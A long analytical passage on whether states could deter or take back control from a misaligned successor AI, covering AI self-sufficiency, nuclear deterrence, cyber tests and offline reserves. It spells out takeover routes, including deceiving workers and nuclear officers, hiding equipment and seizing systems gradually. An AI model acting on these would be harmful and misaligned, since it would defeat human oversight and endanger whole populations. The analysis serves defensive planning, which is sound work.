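Electricity is the likelier bottleneck. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, roughly 1% of the world's supply. If that demand doubled every year, it would reach about a third of today's supply in five years, and in the models, supply doesn't double much sooner than that. Connecting to the grid adds delay. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation. Much of that time goes into studies and approvals, which an AI in charge of the grid could shorten, but somebody still has to make the transformers and put up the lines.

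### The people an AI would still need

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra proposed a test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence for when this would stop being true. She calls a set of AIs self-sufficient if, should every human suddenly die, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely with the machines they had. They would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build robots to do this work. She thinks such a population could exist within five years and probably will within ten.

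Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median is 50 years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this mainly on how slowly working robots have spread. Six years ago he saw robots delivering lunch on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't.

They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies have a strong reason to train AIs on that knowledge, since chip plants can't keep up with demand, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. This is the more important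 part of their disagreement for a successor AI, which might have spent years inside those plants recording what every worker did.

Both forecasts are largely guesswork, because nobody has worked out how many people the present AI industry depends on. Cotra guesses tens of millions and would like researchers to track the number as it falls. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI could get by with a small group of coerced or willing people.

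How quickly a strike could affect the AI depends on which workers walk out. If power station crews did, the AI could lose electricity within hours or days. A strike at chip plants might have little effect for years, because the AI could go on using the chips it had. A state that wants leverage in an emergency should therefore care most about who runs the power stations. It would also need a way to keep hospitals and water pumps running, since a blackout that shut down the AI would shut those down too.

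Cotra's test may also be too strict for this purpose. It requires an AI population that can keep growing, but an AI that had killed its opponents might settle for keeping one power station and a few data centers running for a while. This would be a large risk, since one failure it couldn't repair might shut it down for good. An AI as patient as Bostrom's would probably wait until it had robots before attacking.

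Cotra thinks a superintelligence could also end its dependence on people by having them and simple robots carry out laboratory work that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks that might take decades. If it worked, the AI could become independent without ever building the millions of robots that the states would be watching for.

### Using factories that people already run

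An AI can use human industry without first replacing it. Davidson and Hadshar describe an early stage in which AI directs human workers, and Forethought imagines American AIs telling workers in existing German factories how to make robots. Lee agrees that people with cameras and earpieces could do physical work under an AI's instructions a decade or more before robots could take over the work. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it.

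Workers might cooperate if they didn't know what they were helping to build. People who make motors and pressure hulls have no reason to suspect that the product will hunt their own country's submarines. The AI could buy the parts through ordinary companies, or describe the whole project as ocean research. People's ability to refuse work therefore protects them better against an AI that attacks openly than against one that is still preparing. Cotra also thinks AIs could take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical work, much as human rulers do.

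A jointly built successor could skip much of this deception, because the states would already have given it what it needed. Luuk argues that an AI's effect depends more on its permissions and access than on its intelligence. He points to autocrats of ordinary ability who did enormous harm because they controlled budgets, officials and armies. In his simulations with quick tests, compulsory approvals cut a highly intelligent searcher's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The intelligent searcher wasted little time on bad ideas, so approvals took up a much larger share of its time. States that stopped requiring approvals because the AI had always been right would remove one of the few things that slowed it down.

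For the robot submarine, suppose the tests take 20 months, building a new factory takes 18 and delivery takes two. An AI that had to do these one after another would need 40 months, after raising the money and recruiting people to work for it. A successor that already ran a suitable factory and a fleet of cargo ships could make parts during the tests and store them near where it would use them, so it might be ready soon after the last test. It would save most of that time by using what the states had handed over, and it wouldn't need to be more intelligent than the first AI.

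The states could lengthen the AI's path to physical power again by having people do some of the work. Luuk recommends that critical actions require several people and a physical key. States could also reserve certain jobs for people, such as running power stations or the final stages of chipmaking, even after machines could do them. Binder expects any country that allowed full automation to grow much richer than those that didn't, so each state would be tempted to allow it too. By his arithmetic, though, an economy that kept people in one task out of 20 could still grow up to 20-fold. The reserved task would have to be one that the AI couldn't stockpile for, and the people doing it would have to be able to stop without the AI's permission.

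## Whether nuclear forces would survive and deter

Building an army of robots might take an AI years, but several states already have nuclear missiles, which can deter an opponent that would win an ordinary war. A state with a secure second strike can retaliate with devastating nuclear force even after a first attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought nuclear weapons were revolutionary mainly because a country can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

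Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the stronger one. If the comparison also holds for a successor AI, a large lead in industry wouldn't let it dictate terms to a state that still had working missiles.

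Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to defeat a second strike in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that also makes a podcast:

- An attacker could destroy all the weapons before anyone launches them, which strategists call a splendid first strike.
- It could cut the communications that leaders use to order a launch.
- It could intercept the missiles in flight.

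Lalwani gave the interview with Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, her co-author on a *Foreign Affairs* article about AI and nuclear deterrence. They think deterrence will probably survive AI, but they are much less sure that it will if AI improves faster than states can adapt.

### Finding every weapon at once

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for them, but the sea distorts sound and is full of other noise. According to Winter-Levy, nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with one another.

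An AI could search for missile submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and by sending out fleets of underwater drones. Winter-Levy still expects it to struggle, because most of these drones have little endurance and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them. A navy could also sabotage sensors near its coast or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine. Fearon relays a suggestion that if the oceans did become transparent, countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal.

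Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to finding these in satellite images, but the countermeasures are simple: decoys, nets over roads, and moving at night or under cloud. None of them requires an AI as good as the attacker's, so states with outdated models could still use them.

More sensors might not solve the attacker's problem. Edward Geist sees computing limits on combining their data. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains that some of the data will also be wrong, because of faults or enemy deception, and that a computer can't tell from the readings alone which ones to ignore.

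The computing limits are strict only in the worst case. An attacker might never encounter that case by chance, but a defender with many decoys can try to create it.

Lin also thinks the defender benefits from knowing its own forces better than the attacker does, because it can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. The states might lose this benefit against a successor AI that had maintained their submarines, planned the patrols and written the simulators, because it could know these forces as well as the crews did. To prevent this, the states would have to keep the AI away from their nuclear forces from the beginning.

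An attacker also has to find nearly every weapon. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could be disastrous. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse together, and he doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper that uses game theory, shows why that estimate matters so much. Let *V* be the value of disarming the enemy, *π* the probability that a first strike does so, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* a cost that the attacker pays either way. Attacking is better than leaving things as they are only if

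*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 1. The prize must then be worth more than 102 if the chance of success is 50%, more than about 12 if it is 90%, and more than about 2 if it is 99%. An attacker that can't test its plan doesn't know which of these figures applies.

The formula treats any failure as equally bad, but strategists disagree about how much an attacker gains by destroying most of an arsenal. According to Winter-Levy, many academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons could do so much damage that destroying the rest would matter little. American policy has long favored limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Deciding how much damage is too much is a political judgment, and an AI might make it very differently from a government.

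### Cutting the command links

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the likeliest way for AI to weaken nuclear command systems, and the hardest to assess. The American system consists of more than 150 smaller ones, with considerable redundancy, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 meters underground. An attacker couldn't safely test its malware on the real network, because the other side might detect the test and think a war had begun. Fearon recommends cutting these systems off from other networks and protecting radio messages with printed tables of random codes.

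Cutting leaders off from their nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) says that, on most accounts, Perimeter would try to reach the general staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if nobody answered, would give local commanders authority to launch.

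Fearon expects any loss of communications to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications were repaired. A successor AI could delay the repairs if the states depended on its factories and transport. Disconnecting a command system also protects it less if the AI designed its equipment.

### When interceptors cost less than missiles

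A missile defense may have less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit missiles moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Decoys are also often much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that disarming a nuclear power has been prohibitively expensive but never physically impossible. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralize each weapon the other adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, a state that adds 100 missiles spends $100 million and forces its opponent to spend $1 billion. If AI cuts the opponent's price per interceptor to $100,000, while the state, without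 such an AI, still pays $1 million per missile, the opponent can stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million.

The price of interceptors falls a hundredfold in this example. Elsewhere, Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make an interceptor as cheap as a missile. Research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending at two rocket companies whose accounts he examines. If AI did all of that work for free, a $10 million interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million, so production and parts would have to get much cheaper too. Some parts could. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

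Interceptors also miss. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, gives current American interceptors a 55% chance of hitting. If misses are independent, the defense needs six interceptors for a 99% chance of stopping one missile. At $100,000 each, they cost $600,000 per missile, which still favors the defense. If every missile carries one decoy that the defense can't distinguish from a warhead, the cost doubles to $1.2 million, which favors the attacker. More accurate interceptors would shift the balance back toward the defense.

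But in Pimpale's scenario, the attacker uses satellites and underwater drones to find submarines and destroys most of the other side's weapons in a surprise attack, so the interceptors only have to stop the missiles that are left. Six interceptors for each of 300 missiles would have only about an 8% chance of stopping them all. If the first strike had already destroyed 95% of the missiles, the same defense would have about an 88% chance of stopping the remaining 15. A first strike and a missile defense might therefore succeed together even if each would fail alone. The attacker would still face about a 12% chance of a nuclear explosion on its territory, which a government would be unlikely to consider safe.

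Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead in AI into the ability to carry out such an attack. Replacing deterrent forces takes longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building the first submarine of its new class in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads usually take about a decade. A state that ordered new submarines only when it saw the threat would get them too late and would have to rely on quicker measures, such as building decoys or keeping more of its existing submarines at sea.

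A state might not notice a threat to its nuclear forces. Winter-Levy points out other countries would notice an ocean full of new sensors, but might not notice that an AI had become much better at analyzing data it already had. A successor AI could hide even the new equipment, because states would expect it to launch satellites and survey the seabed as part of its work.

Peace would make a surprise attack easier. Pimpale observes that in peacetime most nuclear weapons are in silos, ports and garrisons with known locations, and only a few submarines are hidden at sea. States that had just ended their rivalry by building a joint AI would be tempted to save money by bringing those submarines home, which would remove the part of the reserve most likely to survive.

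### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use them to keep the Soviet Union from building its own. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

The American nuclear monopoly may not have been a decisive advantage. The United States had at most a few dozen bombs until 1948, while a large Soviet army occupied eastern Europe. The monopoly also didn't stop Stalin from blockading West Berlin in June 1948. Pimpale says the United States briefly had real nuclear superiority in the 1950s, after the monopoly had ended. He adds that many Americans thought their country was close to regaining it in the 1980s. A secret study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions,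 a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos, and the navy could track almost all Soviet missile submarines. The United States didn't attack in either period.

The 1940s show that a monopoly on a powerful weapon isn't enough for domination, and this would be true for an AI too. The restraint of the 1950s and 1980s is less reassuring, because a misaligned AI might not have the scruples that contributed to it. Like the states of those decades, though, the AI would have reason to be cautious because it couldn't be sure an attack would work.

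An AI might also use such an advantage without firing a weapon. Pimpale thinks that if a country openly showed that it could disarm its rivals, they might give in without a war. An AI that could do this might preserve the industry and workers it needed.

### What an AI would have to lose

Nuclear retaliation deters governments mainly by threatening their cities. A misaligned AI has no population to protect and may not care about human deaths, so the states would have to threaten something it needs to achieve its goals. They could aim at its data centers, power stations and chip plants, or try to disable its computers with the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

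How well deterrence works depends on *D*, the AI's losses if its attack fails. Suppose the AI relies on human industry for electricity and spare parts, so *D* is 100 as before. With an even chance of success, it should attack only for a prize worth more than 102. Now suppose it has robots to maintain its machines, and enough copies and power supplies beyond the missiles' reach, so that *D* is only 5. At the same odds, it should attack for anything worth more than 7. Copies alone wouldn't protect it this well, since a backup on a disk is useless until someone provides a computer and electricity.

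Deterrence would be strongest in the early years, while the AI still depended on people, and would weaken as it became self-sufficient. The AI could wait until it expected better odds and smaller losses. The missiles might still give the states time, which would be valuable if they used it to inspect the AI or take back some of its authority.

The states' threats to retaliate must also be credible. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that nuclear threats work only when the country making them has enough at stake to risk a nuclear reply. American nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion didn't threaten the existence of the United States. Goldstein and Salib expect that if advanced AI leaves nuclear arsenals intact, the country with the AI will win wars in third countries but avoid invading its nuclear rivals.

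A successor AI could be careful in the same way. It might take control of a port, then a payment system, then the communications of a police force. No government would start a nuclear war over a port, and by the time the pattern was clear, the AI might control the systems the government needed to respond.

Retaliation would also kill the people the reserves are meant to protect. The AI's data centers would be in the states' own territory, some near cities that use the same power stations. If a state fired a missile at a data center in a neighboring country, the neighbor would have only minutes to decide whether the missile was aimed at the data center or at the neighbor's armed forces. A state wouldn't need nuclear weapons to destroy a data center on its own soil, since its soldiers could use ordinary explosives if they still obeyed orders.

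The threat is most believable against an AI that has already begun to exterminate people, because the survivors would have little left to lose, and least believable against one that takes control gradually and keeps most people comfortable. Goldstein and Salib mention an even more desperate threat, in which a weaker state hides a nuclear stockpile at home and promises to detonate it if attacked, perhaps causing a nuclear winter. Missile defense would be useless against this. An AI that still needed farmers to feed its workers might take the threat seriously, but one that could manage without people would have much less to fear from it.

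*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of simulated crises between leading AI models, in which opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would follow through, and a large arsenal wasn't enough by itself. The models had nothing of their own at stake, so this is weak evidence about an AI that could lose its data centers. But it gives states a reason not to assume that an AI will back down just because deterrence theory predicts it.

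### Deceiving the people who decide

An AI could mislead the people who control the missiles rather than tamper with the missiles themselves. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and told his superiors so. Horowitz uses the incident to show the danger of relying on machines, and warns that people who trust a new technology too much are less likely to look for its mistakes. An officer who had worked with the successor AI for ten years without a false alarm would have little reason to doubt it. The AI could hide a real attack from him or show him a fake one by a neighboring state.

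Such a deception might not need to be very convincing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if disarming strikes become more feasible, nuclear powers will move closer to hair-trigger alert and will have to take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. If states responded to the AI's growing strength by shortening their decision times, the AI could more easily provoke them into fighting one another.

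Governments often promise to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person will always decide whether to launch. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this necessary but insufficient, partly because nobody has agreed on what it means. Even with a human in the loop, a president could decide to launch after reading a false report from an AI.

An automatic launch system would make retaliation more certain and leave no officer for the AI to persuade. Goldstein and Salib think that countries afraid of losing their deterrent might build such systems, or let more people order a launch, even though both would make accidental war more likely. Horowitz similarly expects states that doubt their second strike to use AI more dangerously in their nuclear forces. But an AI that could send false signals to an automatic system might be able to make it fire at another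 country. States would be safer with a few simple sensors that the successor AI had never maintained, and with crews who regularly practiced without its help.

### Sabotage before the lead opens

States could also use force before the AI is strong enough to attack them. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states restrain one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that the resemblance is limited, because nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while this scheme relies on disrupting a project before it produces an overwhelming lead.

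The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and escalate to strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could carry it out because advanced AI depends on huge data centers, which are hard to put underground, and on chips from a fragile supply chain. They want states to treat fully automated AI research as a red line. They say that in most projections such research would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act.

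Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that a nuclear attack is unmistakable but AI improves gradually, so it is hard to say which step should trigger sabotage. Rivals might not know how capable a project had become, and its developers could spread their computing over many sites. Fear of nuclear retaliation might also deter a state from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that thresholds don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

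*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives two reasons a state might sabotage a rival's AI: the rival might gain a strategic advantage, or its AI might be misaligned. A joint project removes the first reason, because no participating state is racing against it. The second remains, but a state that acted on it would damage a system its own economy relied on, and the other owners might treat the sabotage as a treaty violation. If the successor AI monitored compliance, it would be the one reporting the violation. Each state might also wait for another to take the risk.

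Joint ownership makes some practical problems easier. The owners would know where the declared data centers were and could send inspectors. Many of the data centers would be on their own territory, where they could cut the power without attacking anyone. The treaty could give each state the right to do this at any time, without asking the others or proving that the AI was misaligned.

States would sometimes misuse that right to extract concessions, and false alarms would be expensive for everyone. The right would also lose its value if the AI could keep operating in the remaining countries or had taken over the power stations.

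## Whether offline systems, older AIs and dispersed people could take power back

A right to cut the power is useful only if a state still has loyal people controlling the switches and can manage for a while without the AI. Non-nuclear reserves, such as isolated computers, older AI models, hand-run waterworks and trained people, could provide both. To put humans back in charge, a reserve has to survive the AI's attack, be able to act afterwards, and succeed in taking back control. If it has a 90% chance of surviving, a 50% chance of being able to act if it survives, and a 20% chance of restoring control if it acts, its overall chance is 9%, and making survival certain would raise that only to 10%.

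### Reserves on a network

Reserve computers connected to a network might not survive long. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do on simulated company networks. In April 2026, a model completed an attack on a small, weakly defended one for the first time. AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

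*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months on the test network and expected it to hold for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. At that price, attacking a thousand similar networks would cost $168,000, so a state couldn't protect networked reserves just by having many of them.

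The test was easier than a real attack. Nobody defended the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that the results don't show what public versions would do, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A misaligned successor would have no reason to respect such safeguards, but the lack of defenders matters a good deal, because alert staff might notice an intruder at some point in 15 hours, which an AI that relied on concealment would need to avoid. Even on this one network, 12 successes in 12 independent runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

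Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 39% on challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. A state could try to make its reserves as hard to attack as the targets in that category, but it could only guess how long they would hold out against a far more capable AI.

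Most real networks are easier to attack than Zero Energy because they contain old, unrepaired flaws. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in November that AI can now find and exploit "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" on an enormous scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne said developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

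AI that finds flaws also helps defenders, because every repair removes an opportunity for an attacker. But somebody has to check each report, write a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and install it. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and people repair 600, the backlog after a year is 4,800. Dave Chismon, an official at Horne's agency, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, an intruder can change the software in a power station without permission, while the station's owner has to be sure the change won't interrupt the power supply.

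Careful owners can still do much better than careless ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses these attacks exploited were new. Reserves are easy to neglect because nobody uses them every day. After the handover, the successor AI would probably write most of the patches. A state would then have to either leave known flaws in its reserves or install software written by the AI that the reserves were supposed to guard against.

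### Computers with no connection

Physical isolation avoids much of this problem. The models that broke into Zero Energy began with access to the network, so their success doesn't show that they could reach a computer with no network connection. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reject the broader assumption that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent, because the limits of computation, information theory and physics would still apply to it.

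*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an EA Forum reply to the RAND report, argues that defenses that stopped a superintelligence when it tried to do harm would work whether it was misaligned, obeying a hostile government, or released for anyone to download. The reply supports trying to build such defenses but is less optimistic than RAND about the chances of success.

An isolated computer is only as trustworthy as the people and machines that have had access to it. Technicians have to carry data in, and an AI could mislead them. As with its nuclear forces, a state would do best to build its isolated computers before the handover and keep the AI's products away from them afterwards.

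Isolation also makes a computer less able to act, because it can't track or influence outside events without exchanging information. If a courier takes six hours each way between the isolated site and the people carrying out its advice, they can complete two exchanges a day, while the successor can revise its plans thousands of times. If the operators connect the computer to act faster, they expose it to attack.

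Isolated computers are therefore best suited to work that can wait. They could store clean copies of the software that runs pumps and power stations, so engineers could restart equipment without the AI's help. They could also hold records the AI had no chance to alter. If the AI claimed a neighboring state had broken the treaty, old inspection reports might show that the AI was lying. Neither the software copies nor the records would remove the AI from the data centers it already ran.

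### What an older model could do

An older AI model stored on such a computer would probably survive, and it might have been quite good at hacking when its owner stored it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months. But AISI cautions that this finding, based on progress up to February 2026, doesn't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps since then.

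GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy shows how much a modest difference between models can matter on a particular task. A frozen model will fail more tasks like this as it falls further behind, so a state shouldn't count on it to win back data centers from the successor by hacking.

But much of the work after a shutdown, such as scheduling electricity, diagnosing broken pumps and training new operators, wouldn't require beating an opponent. A model that could help with those jobs in 2026 could still help with them in 2036, however far the best AI had advanced. It would have no information on machinery designed after 2026, so its owners would have to keep either the old machinery or good manuals for the new. A state would also have to set aside enough chips and electricity in advance to run the model.

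### What officials lacked in a simulated crisis

The reserves can act only after people decide to use them. RAND studied that decision in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times in 2025. In total, 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials, took the roles of senior American officials advising the president.

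In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players didn't learn until a week later in the story that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They didn't communicate with anyone, and nobody knew what they wanted.

The players couldn't establish who had attacked them, and their other choices depended on it. They wanted to prepare for a conflict, perhaps over Taiwan, if China had done it, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. They could hardly do both at once. They also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which machines they could shut down without shutting down everything, or which infrastructure to unplug first.

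A government that relied on a successor AI for its intelligence would have even more trouble, because it might be unable to check the AI's answer. States could therefore agree beforehand on some steps to take regardless of who was to blame. The players also looked for such steps, and their list included isolating suspect data centers and strengthening the defenses of military communications.

They lacked most of the tools they wanted. They had no quick way to analyze the AI, no reliable plan for switching off selected machines, and no backups for systems such as finance, food and health care. They needed secure communications because the AI had probably compromised the ordinary networks. In every run, they thought a back channel to China would help. They also wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. States that had built a successor together would at least have the diplomatic contacts,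 and they could write the shutdown plan into their treaty.

Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but others objected that crowds might wreck equipment needed for the recovery. The two sides never agreed. A similar dispute could easily arise over a successor AI's robots, since some would be repairing water pipes.

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far. Their pessimism was partly due to the scenario, which gave the AI a week's head start and the players two hours and no preparation. The exercise is better evidence about gaps in governments' preparations than about whether a prepared government would lose.

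### Attacking an AI that has already spread

The players' ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, one of the exercise's designers, then examined three of the most drastic options in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He considers what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He assumes the AI threatens human survival and can keep working without human maintenance.

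One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out a pulse that produces sudden high voltages in wires and can damage electronics. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with time between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

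Nobody can know how well this would work without trying it. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centers may have similar protection. Power lines are more exposed, so the explosions might hurt the AI mainly by cutting off its electricity, but they would also cut off everyone else's. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have crippled their own communications and hospitals for little gain. Vermeer doubts the option is viable.

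He also considers shutting down the internet, which has no single switch. An attempt could target the system that directs traffic between networks, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections. The directory looks easiest, since nine of the 12 organizations that run its main servers are headquartered in the United States. But other computers store copies of its contents, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. A capable AI could also use numerical addresses directly.

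Cutting the internet's physical connections would do more, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic but not stop it. Banks, emergency services and armed forces would lose connections they rely on. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

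Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools are somewhat more likely to work, and less destructive, but still highly speculative. One kind would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. This second kind might escape human control if it had enough freedom to beat the rogue AI, and restrictions strict enough to prevent that might make it lose.

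The hunter would have one advantage in his scenario, because its owners could give it whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal computing power from scattered machines. A successor AI would have that advantage instead, because the states would have given it the data centers, leaving the hunter with whatever computing power they had kept.

Vermeer is looking for something that works everywhere at once, so he leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centers. He accepts that local measures would probably be better when people know where the AI is. The owners of a successor would know where its declared data centers were, so his findings count less against an early shutdown. Once the AI had copied itself to undeclared computers, the owners would face something much closer to his scenario, with the same poor options.

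### Keeping the power off for long enough

Shutting down the grid to stop an AI works only if people can manage without it for longer than the AI can. Suppose the AI's data centers have enough stored fuel for ten days. A city that can manage for only three days would have to restore power before the fuel ran out. If hand-operated pumps, food stores and clinics that work without networks let the city manage for 30 days, it could keep the power off until the data centers ran out of fuel.

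Vermeer's condition for using an electromagnetic pulse applies here too: the attack must do more damage to the AI than to people's ability to resist it. Manual systems help meet that condition while the AI depends on the public grid. They would help much less against an AI with its own solar panels and robots to maintain them. Manual systems also require crews who have practiced recently, because it is hard to learn to run a waterworks from instructions during a blackout.

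RAND has also proposed resilience as a strategy for dealing with rival states. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should be able to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. It recommends making the American AI industry and its supporting systems more resilient, and finding ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. It draws on the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry and is meant to deter other countries.

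Some defensive measures would be useless or harmful against a misaligned successor AI. Spare power supplies and strong defenses make a data center harder for an enemy to disable, but also harder for its owners to switch off. States that fear the AI more than they fear one another should strengthen their waterworks and hospitals and leave the AI's electricity easy to cut. States that fear both face a tradeoff, because fully protecting the data centers from a rival's missiles would also protect the AI from their own attempts to shut it down.

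### The last reserve

If every organized reserve failed, people scattered around the world might still be alive. RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. It found that killing everyone would be very hard, even for an AI that set out to do it, because people are numerous and adaptable and live almost everywhere. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would still leave 820,000 alive.

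The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied that an AI already in control would not need to hurry. It could spend decades finding the remaining groups, or change the environment until they could no longer live in it. The difficulty of killing everyone at once is therefore much less reassuring once an AI has no organized opponents left.

The survivors would also have little power. If 820,000 people increased by 2% a year, close to the fastest the world's population has ever grown, they would need about 465 years to reach 8.2 billion again. They would live in small groups, many with no electricity and no way of contacting the others. Even if some were engineers, they couldn't make computer chips in a village. An AI with working factories could expand far faster, and it might leave the villages alone because they posed no threat.

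Dispersed people have their best chance if the AI attacks too early. An AI that killed its workers while it still needed them would eventually stop running, and the survivors could rebuild without defeating it. They would rebuild much faster if some of them had tools, seeds, printed manuals and practice with old machinery, so these are worth spreading widely even though they wouldn't help win a battle.

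An AI that waited until it could maintain itself would not give them that chance. To recover, the survivors would have to take back power stations and factories from an opponent that had already beaten organized states. Manco Inca's state survived in the forest for decades but never regained the empire.
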